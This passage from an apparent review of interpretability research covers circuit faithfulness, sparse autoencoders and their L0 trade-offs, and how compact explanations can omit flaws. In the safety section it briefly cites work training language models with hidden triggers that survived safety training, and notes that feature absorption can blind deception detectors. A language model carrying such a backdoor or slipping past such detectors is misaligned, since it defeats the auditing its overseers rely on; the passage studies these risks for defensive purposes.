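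The search can also succeed by relying on the LayerNorm rescaling that Zhang guarded against, which enlarges the few surviving activations to make up for the missing ones. Drori tested a similar remedy, freezing LayerNorm so that it divides by the full model's scale on the same input. Freezing led to much larger circuits at the same loss, so the unfrozen search had been relying on the rescaling. But it did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, circuits found with frozen LayerNorm did better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. Drori tuned the search once for each model and task and reused the settings for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

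The other remedy addresses the cancelling nodes by deleting random or deliberately damaging selections of the supposedly irrelevant parts, instead of all of them at once. In the example with four nodes, switching the second node back on reduces the circuit's preference from 3 to 1, and switching on the fourth as well removes it. A circuit that works only when exactly the right nodes are missing fails this test. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same idea to decompose a language model's weights. If two components cancel, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, their method counts both as necessary. The stricter test therefore tends to make explanations longer.

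This remedy has also had mixed results. As described earlier, the finished decomposition survived a short search for damaging deletions but not a long one. It initially needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the methods on matching objectives. Unlike the transcoders, however, their method did not overfit to the kind of ablation it was trained on. A strong enough adversarial search can also combine many tiny, accidental effects until they overwhelm a correct circuit, so researchers have to decide how hard to search. Drori proposes finding a better test of faithfulness, building it into the circuit search, and then checking whether sparse models still have the smaller circuits.

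The choice of replacement values for a group of neurons can reverse a conclusion about what they do. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter when a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. Their values were nearly the same across questions, so the model depended on them but did not use them to tell one capital from another.

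### Simplified models on unfamiliar brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues had already found similar failures without searching for circuits, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict a closing bracket whose partner was at least ten positions back. It learned to compute each position's nesting depth, then use an attention head to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

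To make this head easier to study, the researchers simplified the lists of numbers that determine where it attends, keeping only the few directions in which the lists varied most on a sample of training strings. Explanation size here is the number of directions kept. The researchers then ran the simplified model and compared its predictions with the original's.

The simplified model, with only four dimensions, agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for nesting patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Grouping the numbers into clusters gave a similar gap. A researcher who relied on the four-dimensional model would have concluded that the original had learned something cruder than it had.

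The simplified model's errors seem to come from losing finer distinctions between nesting depths. The directions with the most variation include one that separates odd from even depths, which is often enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings. Finer distinctions vary less across the training data, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation discards them, even if the model needs them for unfamiliar strings. With eight dimensions, the simplified model still failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original model handled correctly.

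Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by outperforming the original model. It made the head attend only to the position it weighted most. The simplified version matched the original on both familiar and new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. This is still a failure of fidelity, since the simplified version didn't reproduce the original's errors. Someone who used it to decide whether the original was safe to use on deep nesting would have been too optimistic.

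Friedman and colleagues repeated the first kind of simplification on models trained on Java programs to predict the next character of code. The simplified versions agreed with the original models less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. The gaps were largest for tasks that need precise copying. For words that had already appeared in the program, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages.

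### Many circuits for one task

Another problem with Drori's 77 circuits is that a search may find many different circuits that all fit the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrated this in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Later work has found the same in language models.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, returned to the task from the previous section in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time when zero ablation removed the rest of the model. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits found this way. Without the penalty, the circuits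 from 20 runs with different random starting points still had only 20 edges in common.

Chen and colleagues used the edges that several circuits shared to find a circuit of three edges, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Judged by size, this is an excellent explanation. The edges form a single chain from the input to the output, so cutting any one of them stops the circuit. But the chain alone does not explain what happened when they cut these edges in the full model. Accuracy stayed above 99% when they cut one edge and fell to about 31% when they cut any two.

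They again explain the abundance of circuits by sums. Each edge contributes a little to the output, and the number of possible subsets doubles with every edge, so many subsets have nearly the same total. Totals can also differ without affecting accuracy, as long as they put the right name ahead. One of their comparisons supports this. Using a method that allowed some information from outside the circuit, they searched for circuits that either got the task right or matched the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% under the first requirement and 34% under the second, which also took more edges (an average of 499 instead of 320). Some of the apparent freedom to choose among small circuits therefore exists because the accuracy requirement is loose.

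Circuits with different edges can still share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common words, and the reverse, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues could also swap internal activations between common and rare words without disrupting the task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a similar check on its own set of alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable, so researchers need to test this case by case.

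Makou and colleagues also found that some tests make small circuits look more accurate than they are. Many studies count only the edges the search selected, but when they run the circuit, they keep every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected outgoing edge. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with running only the selected edges. If the circuit that passed the test had many more edges than were counted, the count is a poor measure of its size.

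Circuits transfer less well when the structure of the task changes instead of its vocabulary. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four standard tasks by changing features such as the sentence structure or the number of people. They compared 136 pairs of variants, extracting a circuit from each variant and testing it on the other:

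| Do the circuits work on each other's variant? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both do | 43 |
| Only one does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Researchers who tested only the first position could report a small, accurate circuit for "finding objects in boxes", even though it explains much less than the whole task.

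Adding more kinds of input to the search doesn't necessarily fix this. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic questions with questions about boxes, the search returned one circuit that did about as well on each task as a circuit found for that task alone. Most of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it combined two mechanisms, and its high fidelity on both tasks didn't show that the model used a single method.

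In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size, so that only the quality of the match could differ. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's on one set of prompts, then measured its fidelity, meaning how often it gave the same answer as the model, on another set. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit with the better score had lower fidelity on the new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs. Some of these disagreements are unsurprising, because a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still give a different answer, and many of the differences in fidelity may be small.

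The choice of ablation could make the ranking much worse. On a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping some edges of a published one. When they scored these with zero ablation, the worse circuit got the better score in 53% of pairs, and in those pairs its fidelity was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. They attribute such errors to the unusual inputs that the remaining parts receive once everything else is removed. As evidence, they found that restoring selected signals from the full model corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent errors. So even if researchers fix the size of a circuit, searching harder for a better score can lead them to a worse circuit.

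A promising alternative is to keep the parts that a search finds repeatedly. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly leaves out parts of image classifier circuits whose place in the circuit is unstable. In repeat searches on images from a different source, the stable circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones, although both varied greatly on one dataset. Dropping unstable parts also makes a circuit smaller, but the smaller size is a by-product of a test related to new inputs.

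### Intermediate steps that disappear

An explanation can also match the model on every possible input and still describe the wrong computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives a small example. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a cross-layer transcoder imitates all of a network's layers together, and a feature computed in one layer can contribute directly to the output of every later layer. This design is meant to represent a feature that persists through many layers only once, which makes circuits smaller.

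The researchers built a network by hand to compute

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*).

The model's first layer computes two XORs, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, it used no second-layer features. Instead, four first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs that make both XORs true, and wrote the final answer directly. The explanation replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Transcoders trained on each layer separately found the second step.

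Counting active features (L0) favors this shortcut. If a first-layer feature is already active, letting it also write to the second layer adds nothing to L0, whereas a separate feature for the second step adds one. The shortcut needs a larger dictionary as the problem grows, but L0 doesn't measure dictionary size. For ten XORs joined by AND, the network would need 21 neurons, while the lookup table would need 1,024 features just for the inputs where the answer is yes.

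Some training methods penalise how strongly features write to each layer, but they often penalise features that write to many layers too little. They treat a feature's outputs to all layers as one long vector and penalise its Euclidean length. Writing equally to nine layers then incurs only three times the penalty of writing to one, instead of nine times. The researchers suggest penalising the output to each layer separately, which would remove this advantage.

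The explanation omits a step but still correctly predicts this network's answers on all 16 inputs. However, if an engineer disables the neuron in the second layer, the network can no longer compute the answer, even though the explanation implies that nothing in that layer contributed to it. Researchers who want to edit a model, or to check whether it computes an answer or has memorized it, need the explanation's intermediate steps to be right as well.

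The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders for separate layers, trained in a similar way, had about the same number in every layer. We would expect this difference if the cross-layer version were moving later steps to earlier layers, but it doesn't prove that.

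The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2, a language model from Google, completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer account, the model mostly looks up the word from the ones before it. The separate transcoders suggested a more general mechanism, including features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. On new text, these features activated where expected in 11 of 20 prompts with such lists and in none of 20 other prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The model therefore seems to use something more general than a memorised sentence, although the cross-layer account could still be right about part of the process.

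### What size adds to a test on new inputs

Once researchers have measured an explanation's fidelity on the new inputs they care about, its small size adds little evidence that it is right. Testing Drori's 77 circuits on a few same-gender prompts would have separated the good ones from the bad, whatever their sizes. Size still affects how much work a reader must do to understand an explanation, and it can be a warning sign when there is a baseline to compare it with. For example, a 30-node circuit for a real task would be suspicious if a nonsense task also took 30 nodes in the same model.

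A small explanation can also help researchers decide what to test. No test set covers every kind of new input, and an explanation that passes on one kind may fail on another. The simplified attention head, for example, passed on new bracket patterns but failed on deeper ones. A circuit with thousands of edges might pass the same tests but give researchers no idea what to try next. Gao and colleagues could see from a four-edge circuit that an unmatched bracket in a comment ought to cause the model to make errors. Ordinary Python code rarely contains such a bracket, so measuring fidelity on it would rarely have tested this case.

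## Experiments on sparsity in learned features

A circuit with four edges is easy to follow only if the reader knows what its nodes respond to. In most language models, a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often replace neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder and judge those features partly by L0, the average number of features active on an input.

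The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap slightly. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", for which a model's activations might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE is meant to recover these directions.

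### What an SAE minimises

Let *x* be the model's activations on an input and *x̂* the SAE's approximation. Apart from a constant, *x̂* is a sum of dictionary directions, each multiplied by a strength *z* that is zero for most features. As Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, the standard SAE minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and *λ* sets how heavily feature activity is penalized. If *λ* is 0.1, using a feature at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. The directions all have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

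The penalty adds up feature strengths because training can't directly minimise L0, the count of active features. Newer designs control L0 through the architecture. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest features on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of *k* per input.

Ratings of interpretability can't guide training directly either, so researchers use L0 instead, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note. This makes some sense because, if a model uses only a few concepts at a time, the sparsest accurate description of its activations might consist of those concepts. Researchers who propose new SAE designs therefore usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with less error at the same L0. But as noted earlier, this comparison would favour a dictionary with a separate entry for every input.

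### How a language model scores a feature

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labeling of neurons. A language model was given passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

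Current methods use simpler tasks, so they need less compute. In "detection", the second model identifies the passages in which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the second model judges whether these are the tokens that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced test.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests how well neurons can be described in a transformer that keeps only its most active ones. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's neurons were easier to describe, which supports sparsity as a guide to interpretability.

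The choice of test passages affects the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mixture that included the passages with the strongest activations, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

The scores do not penalise long descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature whose strongest activations were all on the token "lat". The language model described it as "common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts" and added almost twenty more words. "The token 'lat'" would have been shorter and more accurate. To find out how much length matters in general, researchers would have to compare the scores of descriptions limited to, say,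 five words with those of descriptions limited to fifty.

A lower L0 often raises the interpretability score, as Karvonen and colleagues found, and so does a larger dictionary. But SAEs that differ greatly can get similar scores. When Heap and colleagues cut the number of active features from 32 to 4 and made the dictionary much smaller, reconstruction became clearly worse but the score stayed about the same.

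### Feature absorption

An SAE can also lower its L0 by making a feature less reliable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens start with S, and 10 of those are the word "snake". An SAE could learn separate features for "starts with S" and "snake", or it could build the first concept into the "snake" feature:

| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the other 90 S-words | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
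| Active on "snake" | "starts with S" and "snake" | "snake" |
| Total activations | 110 | 100 |
| L0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the direction for "snake" contains both concepts, so the reconstruction loses nothing. But the general feature now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'snake'". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this problem "feature absorption" and proves that when one concept always implies another, the sparsity penalty falls steadily as the specific feature takes over more of the general one, while the error stays at zero. The penalty falls less if every direction must have length one, because the combined feature then needs a strength of about 1.4, compared with a total of 2 for two separate features.

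They first tested this with four artificial concepts. The SAE recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently, but absorption appeared when the second occurred only with the first. A weaker form appeared even when the second concept accompanied the first only 95% of the time.

The same thing happens in language models. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2, with an L0 of 59, a feature was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Ablating the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, ablating it had no significant effect. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common with a lower L0 and with a larger dictionary.

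Absorption matters most when someone uses a feature as a detector, for example of deception, because the feature may fail to activate in the cases that have a more specific feature of their own. Automated scoring would usually miss these failures. In the example above, the general feature is inactive on 910 tokens, of which only 10 are "snake", so a test with ten inactive tokens chosen at random has about a 10% chance of including a "snake" token.

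### When L0 is too low or too high

Absorption happens only when one concept implies another, or nearly does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that an L0 below the true number of active concepts also corrupts features for concepts that are only correlated.

An example with two concepts shows why. Suppose that, of 100 inputs, 10 contain only concept A, 10 contain only B, 50 contain both and 30 contain neither, always at strength 1. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE may use only one feature per input. If it has the correct directions for A and B, it misses one concept on each of the 50 inputs that contain both, for a total squared error of 50. If the direction for A instead points halfway between A and B, the SAE reconstructs those 50 inputs perfectly and has an error of 0.5 on each of the 10 inputs with only A. Its total error is then 5, a tenth of the error with the correct directions. Chanin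 and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for two concepts and show that training moves away from the correct directions even if it starts there.

Their larger toy model has 50 concepts, of which 11 are active on average. They trained SAEs with three values of L0:

- With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all the concepts correctly.
- With an L0 of 5, every feature mixed several concepts.
- With an L0 of 18, some features were mixed, but many were still correct.

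At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs by their error at a given L0 would therefore favor the trained SAE, even though its directions were wrong. When L0 started too low, at 2, and was raised to 11 during training, many features stayed wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct ones.

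The mixing can also be negative. If two concepts rarely occur together, such as Harry Potter and French poetry, the feature for one may subtract some of the other. Amplifying the French poetry feature to change a model's output would then also push the model in a direction that may have no meaning.

Even with the correct L0, an SAE may not recover the true concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, with 3,200 concepts in a 100-dimensional space and 20 concepts active on average. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some concepts were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the rest recovered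 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

The 50 directions in one toy model can all be at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions, but the 3,200 in the other have to overlap. Superposition implies that language models are closer to the second model, so the clean recovery at an L0 of 11 is probably a best case.

### Sparsity against other measures

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether progress on error and L0 carried over to things that researchers want from an SAE. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 and on a smaller model from the Pythia family, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They then applied eight measures. For seven of them, they describe how the results varied with L0:

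| Measure | Question | L0 that tended to do best |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Does a description predict where a feature is active? | Low |
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when it runs on the reconstruction? | High |
| Absorption | Are general features free of gaps? | High |
| RAVEL | Can an edit move Paris to Japan but leave its language as French? | High |
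| Targeted probe perturbation | Does removing one category's features leave other categories intact? | High |
| Sparse probing | Can one feature identify a concept such as sentiment? | Moderate, in some cases |
| Spurious correlation removal | Can removing a few features stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? | Moderate, in some cases |

Low L0 thus made single features easier to describe but made it harder to separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few features are active, each one has to represent several concepts.

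They also tested a possible remedy for absorption, the Matryoshka SAE of Bart Bussmann and colleagues, which trains a series of nested dictionaries together. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without help from the others, so if it has a feature for "starts with S" but none for "snake", the "starts with S" feature has to be active on "snake" too. At typical values of L0, this design did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, although its reconstruction error was higher than that of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0. Researchers who compared only error and L0 would have rejected it. That comparison can also miss differences between SAEs, since *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two with equal L0 and equal error can preserve different information.

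Matryoshka SAEs are a limited remedy. They often lost their lead at an L0 above 200, and their advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear in the smaller Pythia model. They were also one of the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the concepts in the harder test by Korznikov and colleagues.

### Are more interpretable SAEs more useful?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared automated interpretability scores with usefulness for steering. To steer a model, researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Adding a feature for "cake", for example, should make the text mention cake. Another language model then rates how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the original instruction and how fluent it is, and these ratings are combined into a score from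 0 to 2.

The researchers trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six values of L0, and compared every pair. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, meaning that the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at about 160 and −0.22 at about 520, but only the first is statistically significant. Each group contained 15 SAEs from all three language models, so differences between the models could explain part of the pattern.

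Selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token improved steering. Average scores rose from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, which is still low. The size of an SAE's improvement had almost no correlation with its interpretability (−0.07). The paper interprets this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness, but the improvement is a percentage, and an SAE that steers badly at first can more easily double its score. The overall correlation of 0.30 is more relevant, and it suggests that choosing an L0 to raise the interpretability score will not reliably make the features more useful for steering.

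### Controls with random networks

Heap and colleagues asked whether the interpretability score depends on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs with an L0 of 32 on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

In the largest model, the trained and random networks' scores overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models. A random network can score well because it still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. For example, one feature from an untrained network was active on "trainers". Such features are sparse and easy to describe, but they reflect nothing the network learned.

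Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random networks, features mostly kept responding to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence that SAEs succeed on trained models, not that SAEs fail on them.

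Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another fixed the part that determines when each feature is active. A third let the directions move during training but kept each one close to its random starting point. On Gemma 2, these versions came close to fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
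|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The directions in the third version were not entirely random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could change, which leaves considerable room for learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. The comparison still shows that these measures are not enough to establish that a dictionary is the set of concepts the model uses. The result for *Sparse Transformer* would also be more convincing with a random-weight control, since its score of 0.866 is no higher than the scores in this comparison.

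### Where sparsity helps and where it distorts

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a measurable sign of mixing. Features that mix the same concepts point in similar directions, so the average similarity between pairs of directions should be lowest when there is least mixing. In the toy model, similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with about 33,000 features for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, the features were also best at identifying concepts at about that L0. In one layer of Gemma 2, similarity was nearly flat above 200, so the method is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one.

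Other tests favour different values:

| Test | L0 that did best |
|---|---|
| One feature per first letter, early layers | 25–50 |
| One feature per first letter, later layers | 50–100 |
| Compromise across the measures in *SAEBench* | 50–150 |
| Identifying concepts in over 100 tasks | About 200 |
| RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation | Above 400 |

All of these tests used the same Gemma 2 model, and some also used other models, so their disagreement reflects what each test measures at least as much as which model it used. Reducing L0 from 1,000 to about 200 tends to make features easier to describe and better at identifying concepts, but reconstruction, absorption and the scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation tend to get worse. Between 200 and 50, descriptions tend to improve further, but mixing also increases, so the best L0 depends on the use. Below about 25, only the automated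 interpretability score supports reducing L0 further, and random networks can also do well on that score.

These numbers won't transfer directly to other SAEs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso halved the dictionary in their toy model, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. They also found signs that, in a single Gemma 2 SAE with an L0 of 750, some features were active too often and others not often enough.

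An L0 of 200 is a problem because readers would have to consider 200 descriptions for every token. In the experiments on image classifiers, explanations became much less useful to people beyond 32 concepts. Training the SAE with an L0 of 32 would shorten the list but could change what the features mean. It is safer to train with an L0 of 200 and display only the 32 strongest features, along with how much of the activation the other 168 account for.

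## What compact explanations leave out, and why it matters for safety

Suppose the lender's model from the first section also approves anyone who enters a certain referral code, and 1 applicant in 100,000 gets a loan this way who should have been refused. The three-rule decision set doesn't mention the code, but it still agrees with the model on 99.999% of applicants. It is also smaller than a set with a fourth rule for the code, whether we count rules, conditions or bits.

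Description length can favour the longer explanation if the data contain enough exceptions. Say the fourth rule takes 30 bits to write. A description that reproduces every decision must either include that rule or list the applicants it affects:

| Applicants in the data | Expected exceptions | Bits to list them | Shorter option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 17 | List the exception |
| 200,000 | 2 | 34 | Include the rule |
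| 1,000,000 | 10 | 178 | Include the rule |

With 100,000 applicants, the shortest lossless description therefore omits the rule. A sample of that size also has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions, and in that case including the rule adds 30 bits and saves none. Researchers would need about 300,000 random applicants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception.

More data doesn't help if researchers accept an explanation that is slightly wrong. If they accept a fidelity of 99.9%, the three rules pass no matter how many applicants they check. Bits don't measure harm either, since listing an exception takes about 17 bits whether it costs the lender a dollar or a million. And past data may badly understate how often the flaw will matter, because anyone who learns the code can use it on every application. The concern applies to language models too. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues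 trained some to respond to hidden triggers, and the behaviour persisted through later safety training.

### Explanations that hide an unfair rule

The behaviour that a compact explanation leaves out can be common. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied short rule lists that explain an unfair model but look fairer than the model is. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a given prediction. Of the two models they explained, one predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether offenders in Florida would reoffend.

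| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the model's predictions | 13 points (gender) | 17 points (race) |
| Gap in the explanation's predictions | 5.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Agreement between explanation and model | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance rank of gender or race in the model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance rank in the explanation | Last | 13th |

An auditor who saw only the explanations would have concluded that gender and race hardly mattered. The second explanation should have raised suspicion, because its answers differ from the model's for about a quarter of the people, but the first is harder to dismiss. It was even easier to make explanations of single decisions look fair. For each rejected woman they examined in the census data, Aïvodji and colleagues found an explanation that matched the model's answer for her and showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

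High fidelity does little to protect an auditor from a misleading explanation. Suppose a model approves 30 of 100 men and 17 of 100 women. An explanation that wrongly reports approvals for seven more women has a fidelity of 96.5%, but it reduces the apparent gap from 13 percentage points to 6 because every error raises the women's approval rate.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations change what people decide. Their model, which used race and gender, predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. In a survey, 47 law students had named these as the features such a model most clearly should not use. They most wanted such a model to use past jail terms and missed court dates, which this one ignored. The researchers then showed 41 of the students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and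 asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to be an accident of sampling. Fidelity can't explain them, because it varied by less than two points among the three explanations, and the model's own rules, with perfect fidelity, earned the least trust. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently wasn't enough.

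Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. In their proof, the model uses a prohibited feature, the explanation uses a permitted one, and the two always have the same value, as in the first section's example of postcodes and incomes. More generally, a misleading high-fidelity explanation can exist whenever the permitted features are enough to reconstruct the prohibited ones.

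Both studies show that a compact explanation can score well on fidelity and still omit the one fact its readers would have acted on. Neither varied explanation size, so they don't show that short explanations mislead more than long ones. The obvious remedy is to let readers ask about the missing fact. When six other students could ask how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, only one trusted the model.

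### Which cases compression damages

Compressed networks provide evidence about what tends to disappear when nobody is trying to hide anything. A network with most of its weights deleted still gives nearly the same answers as the original, so it resembles a compact explanation with high average fidelity. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of compression and counted how many of the 1,000 classes had changed in accuracy by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy had.

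| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | n/a |
| 30% of weights deleted | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% deleted | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% deleted | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% deleted | 72.6% | 637 |
| All weights kept, in 8 bits instead of 32 | 76.1–76.5% | 119–144 |

About 50 classes would pass this test by chance, so the result for 30% is weak, but the later results are not. Some classes did better than the overall change would suggest and others did worse. The losses were larger on average than the gains, so a small set of classes accounted for much of the damage.

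The last row shows that the unit of size matters here as well. Storing each weight in 8 bits shrinks the network fourfold, more than deleting 70% of the weights does, yet it affected less than half as many classes. The 8-bit network is the more compressed of the two if size is measured in bits, but it is not compressed at all if size is measured by the number of weights.

Hooker and colleagues also looked at individual images. With 90% of weights deleted, the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks differed from that of the 30 originals on about 10% of test images. These images were hard even for the original networks, which got only 40% of them right. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected images in the sample required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab, compared with 9% of the others. But people also judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong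 or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. So some of what the compressed networks lost was noise, which an explanation can leave out. A count of disagreements doesn't distinguish this noise from rare but real patterns.

In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data, while blond people not labelled male made up 14%. Deleting 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the share of non-blond men whom the networks called blond rose by half, compared with 6% for everyone else.

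That contrast is the paper's main example of uneven damage, but it depends on the kind of error. These are the rates before and after compression, calculated from the relative changes the paper reports:

| Error | Men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a non-blond person blond | 0.9% → 1.4% | 4.1% → 4.4% |
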